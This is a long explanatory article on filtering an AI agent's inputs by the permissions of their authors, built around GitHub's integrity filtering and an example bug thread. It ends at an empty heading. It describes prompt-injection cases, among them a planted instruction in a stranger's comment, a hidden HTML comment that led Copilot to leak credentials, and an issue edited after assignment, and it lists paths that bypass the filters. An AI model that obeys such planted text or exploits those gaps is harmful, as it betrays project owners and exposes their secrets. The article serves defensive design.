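# Filtering an AI agent's inputs by their authors' permissions

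## Why it matters who wrote an agent's inputs

An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs and acts through tools, such as by editing files, running programs, sending email or posting comments. Much of what it reads comes from people who have no authority over it. Anyone with an account can file a bug report that a coding agent will later open, and anyone with an email address can write to an inbox that an assistant sorts. A language model may follow instructions that appear anywhere in its input, so a stranger who can add text to that input can sometimes steer the agent.

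An author filter is a check outside the model that looks up who wrote each piece of text and what privileges that writer has. The model receives the text only if its writer, or someone who approved it, has enough privileges. The code-hosting site GitHub runs such a filter, called integrity filtering, for agents that work on its users' projects. When an agent requests a list of bug reports, GitHub's gateway checks each item, removes those that rank too low and passes on the rest.

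### How text reaches the model

The software around a model assembles the model's input afresh for every call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a list that starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the operator's standing instructions. It then adds a description of what the agent may touch on the machine, any instructions from the user's own configuration, the current folder and, last, the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

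The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to read a file. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the list and runs the model again on the whole list. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls, which can take hundreds of rounds for one request. The context window is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. Engineers measure its maximum size in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes as numbers.

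Messages from other people arrive by the same route. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a user of the code editor VS Code asking what a particular GitHub issue contains. An issue is a bug report or request with a comment thread beneath it. The model replies with a request to fetch the issue, and the editor fetches it and adds the result to the conversation as tool output. The editor sends the conversation as structured data with a separate, labelled entry for each message, but on the server the entries are "blended into a single text prompt".

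*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a chat template writes an agent's inputs one after another, with special marker tokens between them to show where the user's request or a tool's output begins. The template differs from model to model. The model runs the same computation over an operator's instruction and a line in a fetched email, and only the markers distinguish them.

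The markers also don't reliably show who wrote a piece of text, because they record only how it came in. A whole comment thread comes back as one tool result with one role, even if fifty people wrote it. Any posters' names are just more text inside that result, and anyone can type a name. So even a model that followed the order of roles perfectly would have no reliable basis for treating a maintainer's comment differently from a stranger's in the same thread.

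### Prompt injection, and the people behind the text

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make the agent do what the person who planted it wants. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model complies.

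In SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database engine never executes the data. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate category for commands. Developers can train a model to prefer some sources over others, or mark untrusted passages, but the evidence reviewed in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that these measures only partly reduce the risk.

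Another approach is to look for the attack in the text and block it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub Next, the research group that built GitHub's filter, reports that attackers respond by rephrasing, splitting an instruction across several fields or wrapping it in harmless prose, and that maintainers then tighten the detector until its false alarms make the system unusable. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves that a checker that doesn't know who wrote a text can tell a forged record from a genuine one only as well as the differences between the two texts allow. If a forger writes exactly as the real person would, telling the records apart requires knowing who wrote them, and that information has to come from outside the text.

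An author filter does not check whether a comment contains an attack, so it removes a good deal of text that contains no instructions. It also removes injections that would have failed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, since a model may read a planted instruction and carry on with its work.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". For agents, it helps to use the word more broadly, for any person, account or program that can write text or hold permissions, including strangers who hold none. A *permission* is a particular form of allowed access, such as the right to read a file, as distinct from the right to change it. The *author* of a text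 is the principal who wrote it. A website can usually identify only the account that posted a text, and someone else may have written it.

### A thread with five items

Suppose a public project's calendar program crashes when it imports certain files. Mira, who maintains the project, opens an issue. Four more items follow.

| Item | Posted by | Standing in the project | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
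| Mira's issue | Mira | Maintainer: can change the code and accept changes from others | A description of the crash and a request to fix it |
| Cal's log | Cal | Contributor: Mira has merged one change of Cal's into the project | The program's error log, which points to the code that reads dates |
| Sol's comment | Sol | Stranger | A short calendar file that triggers the crash every time |
| Max's comment | Max | Stranger | A planted instruction, addressed to any AI agent that reads the thread, asking for a change that has nothing to do with the bug |
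| Mira's reply | Mira | Maintainer | Max's comment quoted in full, with a line from Mira underneath: this is off topic, and the fix must not alter how existing files open |

Mira now gives the bug to a coding agent. The agent can read the thread, edit the code, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that enters the project once a maintainer merges it. Which of the five items should it read?

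By default, an agent usually reads all of the comments. GitHub Next observes that most agents give every comment equal weight, whereas a human maintainer would have dismissed Max's at a glance. Without a filter, the planted instruction enters the context twice, once under Max's name and once under Mira's, and the agent reading it has tools that can change the code.

Keeping only Mira's messages would remove Cal's log and Sol's file, the two most useful things in the thread for finding the fault, and would still let in Max's instruction, which is inside Mira's reply. Dropping that reply as well would exclude Max's instruction, but it would also remove Mira's warning about existing files, which is an instruction from the only person in the thread entitled to give it.

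The usual tests make it easy to underrate the loss of useful text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that existing benchmarks mostly set tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. A defence can score well on such tasks even if it discards everything else the agent finds. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to work out its next step from what it reads along the way, and tested eight defences on it. None protected the agent reliably while also letting it do useful work and respond quickly. Fixing Mira's bug also depends on what the agent reads along the way, since the issue describes what went wrong and the rest of the thread shows where.

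Ideally, Mira would want the agent to use Sol's file as evidence without taking orders from Sol. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) states the principle: untrusted content can supply information and even guidance for the task, but it cannot by itself authorise a departure from what the user asked. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, make a similar distinction between evidence that is relevant to a decision and evidence that has the authority to settle it. They also measured how much the source affects models' actions, using 450 controlled tasks and several families of open-weight models. Trusted and untrusted variants of a task led to different actions in 5.4% of the cases with competing evidence and 1.7% of those with supporting evidence. These rates are small, but they do not by themselves show whether a model disregarded the source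 or had no use for the evidence either way.

An author filter either admits an item or drops it, so it cannot admit an item only as evidence. Once the text is in the context, the model may treat it as evidence or as an instruction.

Ranking authors does not solve the thread's problem either. GitHub, for example, ranks maintainers above past contributors and past contributors above strangers. A cut-off just below Cal would admit the log and exclude Max's own comment. This is an improvement, but a single merged change is weak evidence that someone can be trusted, since it may only correct a spelling. Sol and Max have the same standing, so any rule based on standing alone must either exclude the test file or admit the attack. To tell them apart, someone with privileges has to read Sol's comment and approve it, which is why the definition of an author filter allows for approval. Mira's reply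 is a different problem, because the account that posted it is trustworthy but half the words are Max's.

Whose text an agent should read also depends on its job. An agent that only sorts and labels incoming issues has to read what strangers write, and one that looks for spam has to read what Max writes. GitHub recommends a high cut-off for agents that change code and the lowest one for spam detection, provided that the spam detector's output is reviewed before anyone applies it.

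### Starting, reading and acting

Discussions of agent security often conflate who may start an agent, whose text it may read, and what it may do. GitHub's system for running agents on a repository controls each separately. The "roles" setting restricts who can start a run, by default to people with write access or higher. The integrity filter controls whose text the agent reads. The agent has read-only access by default, and a separate job makes any changes it requests, limited to the kinds of output the project has listed.

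A limit on who can start an agent can be mistaken for a limit on whose text it reads. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code for issues assigned to it. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it responds only to users with write access, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that it ignores comments from everyone else. But a maintainer may assign it an issue written by someone without that access. The design assumed that the maintainer had vouched for the text the agent would read. In May 2025, the security researcher adnanthekhan reported in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that the issue's author could still change that text after the maintainer had looked at it. Combined with a second flaw, which let outsiders trigger automated jobs that the agent had written, this could have exposed the passwords and keys stored with the project. GitHub fixed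 the second flaw within days and the first in July.

In the calendar project, likewise, Max cannot start the agent. Max does not need to, because Mira will.

Limits on what an agent can do hold whatever the agent has read. David C argues that designers should put more effort into ordinary code that enforces such limits than into keeping malicious text away from the model. In this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The Copilot cloud agent, for example, can push to only one branch (a working copy of the code) in one repository. If Mira's agent has the same restriction, Max can use a successful injection to add a line to a pull request, but Mira still has to merge it. She can't tell from the restriction which line came from Max, so she has to catch it in review, whereas a working filter would have kept the agent from writing it.

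David C also passes on a rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, Mira's agent could read the entire thread, including what Max wrote, but could then do only what a stranger can. On a public GitHub project, a stranger can still copy the code, repair the copy and propose the change, without access to the project's stored keys. That may be all the access the agent needs to fix a crash in a calendar import.

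## The rule for admitting text by its author's standing

An author filter assigns each item of text x an *integrity level* L(x), a rank of trust based on the author's standing and any approval the item has received. Each agent has a *threshold* m, the lowest level it may read. The filter admits x to the agent's context window only if L(x) ≥ m.

The levels run in a single order from lowest to highest, so an agent with a low threshold reads everything it would read with a high one, and possibly more. Comparing a level with the threshold is trivial. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining L, because a project has to decide what evidence about a writer or an item should count toward trust.

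### GitHub's five levels

GitHub's integrity filtering, part of its Agentic Workflows system, is the fullest deployed version of this rule. It ranks items on five levels, from highest to lowest: `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved`, `none` and `blocked`. A project can set any of the first four as the minimum level for items its agent receives, so `blocked` items never reach the agent.

| Level | What starts there |
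|---|---|
| `merged` | Pull requests that the project has merged, and commits (saved changes) on its main branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items by the repository's owner, by members of the organisation that owns it and by invited collaborators; pull requests from a branch of the repository itself; everything in a private repository; items by recognised bots |
| `unapproved` | Items by past contributors, and by "first-time contributors" |
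| `none` | Items by people who are new to GitHub or have no association with the repository |
| `blocked` | Items by accounts on the project's block list |

Most items get their starting level from the *author association*, a value GitHub attaches to each issue, comment and pull request to show how its writer relates to the repository. Pull requests from a branch of the repository itself are an exception, because only someone with write access can put a branch there. Outsiders have to propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository.

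`unapproved` and `none` are closer than their names suggest. GitHub defines a first-time contributor as someone who has not committed to the repository before, and a first-timer as someone who has never committed to GitHub at all. A newcomer with one commit in an unrelated project can therefore rank level with Cal, whose code Mira has reviewed. The association is also not always right. A comment in *First-contribution autolabeler*, a script that labels newcomers' pull requests, describes a suspected bug that makes GitHub report these newcomers as having no association. GitHub's filter would then put them at `none`.

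### How a project changes an item's level

A project can override the starting level for particular accounts or items. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* fixes the order for the gateway, the program that sits between the agent and GitHub. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) The gateway applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the level is `blocked`.
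2. If the item carries a refusal label, the level is `none`.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is `approved`, or the starting level if that is higher.
4. If the item carries an approval label, the level is again `approved` or the starting level, whichever is higher.
5. Otherwise the item keeps its starting level.

The third and fourth rules give the same result, so their order makes no difference. Both negative rules come before them, so one label is enough to demote a suspicious post even if the project trusts the account that posted it.

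Some agents can still read an item that has a refusal label. The label lowers the item to `none`, and the specification includes a test to confirm that an agent with its threshold at `none` still reads the item. An issue labeled "do-not-automate", one of GitHub's sample names for such a label, would still reach a spam detector running at the lowest threshold. To hide the issue from every agent, the project would have to block its author, which also hides everything else the author has posted.

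Emoji reactions can also change an item's level if the project turns that feature on. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator promotes the item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or a confused face from anyone in those roles lowers it to `none`. In GitHub Next's order of evaluation, disapproval overrides a thumbs-up, an approval label and the trusted list, and the block list overrides everything.

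That order leaves out refusal labels, and the specification's order leaves out reactions, so neither determines the level of an issue that has both a refusal label and a thumbs-up. Refusals take precedence in every documented conflict, but a project that relies on them doing so here should test it. The sources also differ, less seriously, on disapproval. GitHub Next says it caps an item's level, while GitHub says it sets the level. The result is the same at the default of `none`. If a project changes that default to `unapproved`, a thumbs-down on a stranger's comment would leave the comment at `none` under a cap, but would raise it to `unapproved` if disapproval sets the level.

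Organisations can keep the lists of accounts and labels centrally, and the gateway adds the organisation's entries to the project's own. A project therefore can't remove an account from the organisation's trusted list, but it can override that trust by blocking the account.

### Defaults and the log

By default, the gateway applies a threshold of `approved` to public repositories and no filter to private ones. Setting the threshold to `approved` for a private repository would change little, because every item there starts at that level. The first version of GitHub's *Integrity Filtering* (2026) explains that this is because only collaborators can reach those items. But GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* shows that people with the lowest role, Read, can open issues and comment. Text from a contractor with read-only access to a private repository therefore starts at the same level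 as text from its administrator.

The gateway removes items without telling the agent, so an agent that asks for all open bugs may report the length of the filtered list as the total. The gateway records each removal in a log for the maintainers, with the tool call, the writer's account name and association, and the reason. GitHub Next suggests starting at `approved`, reviewing the removals and then adjusting the threshold. A maintainer has to open a removed item to find out whether the agent needed it.

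### The guard and the reference monitor

The gateway splits the work between two components. A *guard* contains the GitHub-specific logic, such as what a collaborator is and which commits are on the main branch, and uses it to assign each item a level, expressed as a set of tags. A *reference monitor*, the usual term in computer security for a component that checks every access, then compares the item's tags with the tags that the agent requires, treating them as strings with no meaning.

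In this form, the filter admits an item if its tags include all the required ones. In GitHub's logs, removed items at `unapproved` carry the tag for `none` as well as their own, which suggests that each level keeps the tags of the levels below it. Cal's log would then have the tags {none, unapproved}. An agent with its threshold at `approved` also requires the tag "approved", so the monitor removes the log. When tags accumulate this way, checking for the required tags gives the same answers as L(x) ≥ m.

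The design comes from decentralised information flow control (DIFC), and the idea of refusing to read less trustworthy data goes back to Kenneth Biba's integrity model of the 1970s. The design lets GitHub add another source, such as the chat service Slack, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. A small monitor is also easier to check thoroughly. However, the monitor can't correct a guard's mistakes. In an example from GitHub Next, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the guard labels the attacker's comments `approved`, and the monitor admits them.

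### The calendar thread at each threshold

In Mira's thread, Mira's two messages start at `approved` and Cal's log starts at `unapproved`. Sol and Max have no association with the project, so their comments start at `none`.

| Threshold | What the agent reads | Useful text lost | Max's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `merged` | None of the five items | All of it, including the bug report | Absent |
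| `approved` | Mira's issue and reply | Cal's log, Sol's test file | Present once, in Mira's reply |
| `unapproved` | Mira's issue and reply, Cal's log | Sol's test file | Present once, in Mira's reply |
| `none` | All five items | None | Present twice |
| `approved`, with a thumbs-up from Mira on Cal's log and Sol's comment | Everything except Max's own comment | None | Present once, in Mira's reply |

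The strictest threshold doesn't suit this job, because it admits only merged changes and bug reports are never merged. GitHub Next recommends it for agents that review or tidy up code, which can work from changes the project has already accepted. To fix the crash at that threshold, the agent would need Mira to describe the bug in its instructions.

Choosing between the two middle thresholds means deciding whether Cal's log is worth the risk of reading text from other people with Cal's standing. Both thresholds exclude Sol's file, but Mira can restore it by giving Sol's comment a thumbs-up, which takes a second once she has read it. A label would not help, because labels apply to whole issues and pull requests, not to comments. Max's instruction gets through at every threshold that admits Mira's reply, because the guard ranks the reply by the account that posted it.

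### Permission, association and endorsement

GitHub says of the filter, "Rather than filtering by permissions, it filters by trust". In practice, an item can reach `approved` on three kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways: its writer holds a real permission, its writer has a looser association with the project, or someone else has vouched for the item.

Write permission is the most direct evidence of an author's standing. GitHub's older filter, lockdown mode, relies on it by showing an agent only content from people with push access, meaning the right to change the code in the repository (GitHub, 2025). When the agent's job is to change code, a good argument for this test is that someone who can already push changes gains little by steering an agent that proposes them.

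Association is a weaker test because it doesn't show that an author can push code. According to GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization*, members of an organisation have only the Read role on its public repositories by default. Pushing code requires Write, two roles higher. Invited collaborators can hold any role. In a company with thousands of employees, every one of them may write at `approved` in every public repository the company owns, though most could not change the code. Steering the agent would give a read-only employee real power they didn't already have.

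GitHub nevertheless said that a threshold of `approved` gives most public repositories protection equivalent to lockdown mode. That is true of a project like Mira's if everyone at `approved` can also push, but doubtful for a large organisation with many read-only members.

Associations can also rank people too low. *Use collaborator permission API for restricted-paths-guard trust check* (rwgk, 2026) describes a check that NVIDIA ran on pull requests to one of its public projects. The check read the author association from the notice that GitHub sends when someone opens a pull request. These notices listed two members of NVIDIA's organisation as contributors, although both had the high-level Maintain role. When rwgk queried GitHub directly, it returned the right association for both. GitHub's gateway reads the responses to live queries, so this error need not affect it.

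NVIDIA's project switched to querying each author's permission instead. It later began trusting authors with the Read role, after the check had flagged an insider who had it. But anyone can read a public repository, so GitHub may report Read for a stranger. The next fix, *CI* (rwgk, 2026), stopped trusting Read and accepted either current organisation membership or a role of Triage or higher. That version still trusts a member who has read-only access. By then the project had used four definitions of an insider for a check that only decided which pull requests needed an extra review.

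*Endorsement* is an act by a trusted principal that raises the integrity level of someone else's text. Of the three, only endorsement can separate Sol from Max. GitHub accepts several forms of endorsement, and who can give it depends on the form.

| Endorsement | Who can give it | What it applies to | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | People with the Write role or higher | A pull request | `merged` |
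| Approval label | People with the Triage role or higher | An issue or pull request | At least `approved` |
| Thumbs-up or heart | By default, owners, members and collaborators, whatever their role | An issue, pull request or comment | At least `approved` |

Someone with the Triage role, who can't push code, can promote a stranger's issue to the level at which a coding agent will read it. A read-only member can't apply the label but can get the same result with a thumbs-up if reactions are enabled. A project can block the thumbs-up route by raising the level it requires of endorsers. The gateway's published rules check only whether the label is present, so the project has to control who can apply it, including any agent that labels issues. If a triage agent could apply the approval label, a stranger who steered the agent could obtain an endorsement.

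An endorsement also needs to apply to a particular version of a text. A merged commit can't change afterwards, which is one reason GitHub Next gives for ranking it above a comment. But Sol can edit the comment after Mira's thumbs-up, and the published order of evaluation has no step for edits. The Copilot cloud agent had a similar flaw in 2025, when an issue's author could change the issue after a maintainer had looked at it.

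### When a stranger's change ranks highest

Merging counts as the strongest endorsement, so a stranger's merged pull request outranks an issue that Mira wrote herself. This makes some sense, because the merged code is now part of the calendar program, and the agent has to read it to repair the program. Someone with write access has also accepted the code, whereas Mira's issue may not have had any review.

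But a pull request contains more than code. Suppose Max corrects a spelling mistake in the project's manual and Mira merges the correction. Mira checked the spelling but had no particular reason to examine Max's description of the change as possible input to an agent. The whole pull request now ranks as `merged`, so an agent with the strictest threshold can read it, including the description. The merge also makes Max a past contributor, so Max's comments elsewhere in the project rise from `none` to `unapproved`. A maintainer who merges a trivial fix probably does not intend either effect.

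The project can add a refusal label to the pull request or put Max on the block list, but only after someone notices the problem.

### One threshold for every subject

L(x) depends on who wrote the item and who endorsed it, not on its subject. Mira's comment on the calendar code gets the same level as her comment on somebody else's software, although she may know nothing about that software.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied what happens when a genuine, correctly identified author makes a claim they have no standing to make. They asked agents to choose between two software packages. In the attacked cases, one publisher's description contained no instruction but included a false statement about the rival package, for example that its developers had stopped maintaining it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 cases, and gpt-oss-120b did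 so in 66 of 90. Neither model chose wrongly in any of its 90 control cases, which omitted the false statement.

Knowing the author's identity does not stop this attack, because the publisher wrote the description and was entitled to publish it. Louck and colleagues propose checking each claim separately. Their rule admits a claim if its author is also its subject, or if the platform has named the author as an authority on that kind of fact. A publisher may describe its own package but may not say that a competitor's package is no longer maintained. Applying the rule does not require checking whether the claim is true.

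In the calendar thread, the same idea would give each item a separate level for each subject. Sol is the best available witness to which file crashed the program on Sol's computer, but has no standing to say how existing files must behave after the fix. With a single threshold, denying Sol authority over how existing files behave also means discarding Sol's evidence about the crash.

The finer rule is harder to operate. Software has to extract the claims from ordinary prose and work out what each one is about, and someone has to decide who may speak on which subjects. Louck and colleagues used a language model for the extraction. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs of honest package and product descriptions, and three of the five flags on software packages were real claims about another package. Package names make it easy to identify what a claim is about, but a thread about a crash has no subjects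 that clear. As Louck and colleagues acknowledge, the rule also doesn't catch text that plants a new criterion for the agent's decision, since such text makes no claim about any of the options. An author filter is useful against that kind of text.

### The cost of excluding outsiders

Some agents are meant to read text from strangers, for example to triage (sort) incoming reports or detect spam, and a high threshold removes that text. GitHub therefore lists triage, planning and spam detection among the reasons to turn lockdown mode off.

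GitHub's use of its own software supports this. The project that develops Agentic Workflows runs dozens of agents on its public repository and publishes automated reports on what the filter removes. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for 19 March lists 1,543 removals in 52 runs, nearly all on a single day. Two agents, one for triage and one for moderation, account for 80% of the removals. The 1 April edition lists 439 removals in 13 runs, with 72% from two triage agents. Those agents tried to read issues from outsiders, failed, and tried again in the next scheduled run.

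Lowering the threshold to `unapproved` does not let a triage agent see everything, because by GitHub's own definitions that threshold still removes all content from people with no association. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends `unapproved` for triage and wrongly says its triage agent sees all incoming content, so that nothing is silently ignored.

If the tags accumulate as they appear to, only 14% of the removals in the March report and 22% of those in the April report involved items at `unapproved`. Lowering the threshold by one level would have restored those items and left the rest hidden. A triage agent that is meant to see everything needs a threshold of `none`. The filter then stops only blocked accounts, and the project has to rely on limiting what the agent can do.

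The other reply is to keep the threshold high and have people approve individual items. This works for Mira's thread, which has three outside comments to read. But GitHub Next considers it impractical for maintainers to vet everything an agent sees, and a maintainer who must read every report before the triage agent does gains little from the agent. Maintainers may not do even a little of this work. Two outsiders' issues turn up in nearly every run of the triage agents covered by the April report, which recommends approving or closing them, though either would have taken a maintainer only moments.

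The same report suggests automatically approving issues that meet certain quality criteria. This would require less human attention, but criteria based on the text would bring back the kind of detector that attackers defeat by rephrasing. Criteria based only on the author's association would amount to lowering the threshold.

Removals later became much rarer. GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) for 18 May lists 33 in a week, most of them again from a triage agent. The total alone does not show whether the maintainers had approved more items, changed some thresholds or received fewer reports from strangers.

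All these figures count removals, and one issue can be removed dozens of times if several agents keep requesting it. They don't measure how much the removals hurt the agents' work. When removals from another of the project's workflows rose in April, an automated review by GitHub (2026) did not determine whether the filter was working correctly or producing false positives.

Louck and colleagues' package experiment comes closer to measuring lost usefulness, though it concerns shopping for software, not bug reports. Deleting whole descriptions changed 12.7% of honest choices on one model and 21.0% on the other, while deleting only the sentences their check flagged changed 0.9% and 2.6%. A changed choice is not always a worse one, but the difference suggests that an author filter sacrifices a lot of usefulness when it removes an entire item because of one doubtful part.

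For a busy project, the arrangement in GitHub's guide probably takes the least maintainer time, provided that the triage agent's threshold really is low enough for it to read everything. The triage agent can only label and comment. Maintainers read and endorse only the outside text that a coding agent needs for the bugs they have decided to fix, and other reports wait. In Mira's project, she would read Sol's comment on the day she assigns the crash.

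## Who may start the agent and whose text it reads

When Mira assigns the calendar crash to a coding agent, the software has to decide whether each other person in the thread may also start an agent run (*trigger permission*) and whether the agent may read that person's text once a run has started (*context visibility*). An agent that checks only trigger permission will ignore a request from Max but still read Max's comment when Mira starts it.

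When a run starts on a schedule, there is no triggering user whose permissions can be checked. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes agents that run hourly, daily or weekly, and a nightly run may read whatever people have posted since the night before. Automations can also start when someone opens an issue or pull request, and GitHub added comments as a trigger in August (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access, though a project can choose to allow them. If a contractor with read-only access opens an issue, the default prevents that event from starting a run, but it does not alone hide the issue from the next scheduled run.

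### Copilot's write-access rule

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, restricts both who can start it and whose text it reads. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that the agent would act on a pull request comment only if someone with write access mentioned it by name. Users had complained about the earlier behaviour, and the change let them leave notes for each other without the agent treating the notes as commands.

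That change concerned who may trigger the agent. GitHub's documentation on risks and mitigations also covers what the agent reads, stating that comments from people without write access are "never presented to the agent". Its troubleshooting page says only that Copilot does not respond to these comments. An agent could read them without responding, so a project that relies on the rule to keep them from the agent is relying on the first statement.

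The stronger rule leaves the agent with Mira's issue and reply from her thread, the same two items as a threshold of `approved`. The two rules would give different results in a large organisation, because Copilot's rule excludes read-only members. Copilot's documentation describes no equivalent of a thumbs-up for letting Sol's test file back in, so Mira would have to copy the file into her own comment.

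### A stranger's issue, assigned by a maintainer

The rule that hides a stranger's comments from Copilot doesn't apply to an issue the stranger wrote once a maintainer assigns it to Copilot. If Max puts text in an issue and Mira assigns that issue to Copilot, the text becomes part of Copilot's task, even though the same text would be hidden from Copilot if Max posted it as a comment.

GitHub's principles for agent security raise the question of whether the order in such a case came from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it. Copilot's records point to the person who assigned it, who appears as co-author on the agent's commits and can't approve the resulting pull request. This is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible, but it makes every assignment an endorsement of somebody else's text. The endorsement means little unless Mira can see everything the agent will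 read and the agent reads the version she saw.

The flaw that adnanthekhan reported in 2025, a time-of-check to time-of-use error, broke the second condition. An author could change an issue after its assignment, then restore the original wording within seconds and delete the record of the change, so a maintainer who checked afterwards would find nothing wrong. adnanthekhan considers this worse than hiding an instruction where people rarely look, because even a careful maintainer could not have found it.

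An attack published on 15 April 2026 broke the first condition. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes successful attacks on three agents that work on GitHub, including Copilot. For Copilot, Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid the real instruction in an HTML comment, which GitHub's web page does not display. Once someone assigned the issue, the agent followed the hidden instruction and put four access credentials into a pull request that the attacker could read.

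GitHub's documentation says Copilot never receives text from HTML comments in issues. Guan's result contradicts this, and neither source explains the discrepancy. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue. It reopened the report after Guan showed that the software was designed to keep those credentials from the agent, then paid a $500 reward and said it was looking for ways to restrict access to them. Its published reply does not address the hidden text.

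### One unchecked path is enough

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which supplied the definition of a principal, also sets out the rule of *complete mediation*. This rule requires a system to check every access to every object. For an author filter, the object is a piece of text and the access is its entry into the context window, so the filter must cover every path into that window. An attacker can usually choose where to write, so if a project filters comments but not titles, the attacker will put the injection in a title. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. Copilot failed in this way when it read an issue that had changed since it was assigned.

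GitHub's Agentic Workflows has several such paths, and GitHub does not describe the same checks for all of them.

A workflow often needs the text of the event that started it, such as a new issue it has to label. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how this text reaches the agent. One job checks the role of the person who caused the event. The next cleans the issue's title and body, or the comment, and passes the text on for the agent's prompt. The cleaning stops usernames from sending notifications, removes links to unapproved sites and truncates anything over half a megabyte. It also replaces the angle brackets of HTML tags with parentheses, which leaves the words of a hidden HTML comment in the text. An instruction in plain English passes through unchanged, although GitHub's diagram labels the output "Safe for AI consumption".

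GitHub describes no author check at this step. The role check has the same effect as long as the person who caused the event also wrote the text. Under the default setting, when Max opens an issue, the run stops before the agent starts. But a project whose triage agent should respond to strangers has to open the role check to everyone, using the setting that GitHub's instruction file for workflow authors lists as "all". And some events involve one person acting on another's text, so when Mira assigns or labels Max's issue, the check applies to Mira's role even though Max wrote the text.

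The sources conflict on whether integrity filtering closes this gap. GitHub's guide to automated maintenance says the filter removes untrusted authors' content before the run starts. The filter's reference page says it works on requests that the agent or a setup step makes to GitHub, and pasted text needs no such request. Maintainers can check by opening an issue from an outside account and reading the prompt that GitHub saves with each run.

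The filter was built for tool results and command-line fetches. According to GitHub Next, it covers the agent's tool calls and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which an agent can also use to fetch a thread. Both return separate items, each with an attached author that the filter can check.

Files and web pages don't come in that form. If a workflow downloads the branch behind Max's pull request so that an agent can test it, the agent reads Max's files from the disk. The system's firewall limits which websites an agent can reach, but it checks the site's address, not who wrote the content. An agent with a web tool and access to github.com might therefore load the public page of a thread whose comments the gateway would have removed. GitHub's description of the filter doesn't cover either route.

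A workflow can run ordinary commands in setup steps before the agent starts, for example to download all open issues into a file. The agent later reads that file without going through the gateway, so GitHub sends `gh` requests in setup steps through a proxy that filters the replies. According to GitHub, the proxy applies only some of the project's rules.

| Rule | Agent's own requests | Setup steps | What the omission does |
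|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Applied | Applied | |
| List of permitted repositories | Applied | Applied | |
| Block list | Applied | Not applied | A blocked account's text keeps its starting level |
| Refusal labels | Applied | Not applied | A refused issue keeps its starting level |
| Trusted list | Applied | Not applied | A trusted outsider's text may be missing |
| Approval labels | Applied | Not applied | An approved outsider's issue may be missing |

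The proxy leaves out the last four because the system computes those lists only after the proxy has started. Missing text from a trusted outsider is a nuisance, but leaving out the block list and refusal labels matters more, since a maintainer uses them to exclude something on purpose. If an attacker takes over a collaborator's account and Mira blocks it, the agent's own requests stop returning the attacker's comments, but a setup step with a threshold of `approved` still downloads them.

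The default settings may leave a larger gap. GitHub's compiler, which turns a project's workflow file into the form that runs, adds the proxy when the file sets a threshold. The default threshold for public repositories takes effect only once the workflow is running. Together, these rules imply that a public project relying on the default has no proxy, and that its setup steps fetch strangers' text unfiltered. Writing `approved` into the file should remove the doubt.

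**Events that are not messages.** An agent connected to a chat service may also get notices when someone reacts to a message, pins one or joins a channel. Nobody has written to the agent, so a developer may check senders only in the code that handles messages. But the software has to turn a notice into text before a model can use it, and that text may include a display name that a stranger chose or the full pinned message. In some designs, the notice also starts the agent.

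A notice about someone's action needs one permission check on the person who acted and another on whoever wrote any text it includes. If Mira has the required permission and Max doesn't, a notice that Mira pinned Max's comment passes the first check, but the comment fails the second. On GitHub, a thumbs-up adds no text to the agent's context, but where reactions count as endorsements, it can admit text written by someone else.

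### How often projects paste in strangers' text

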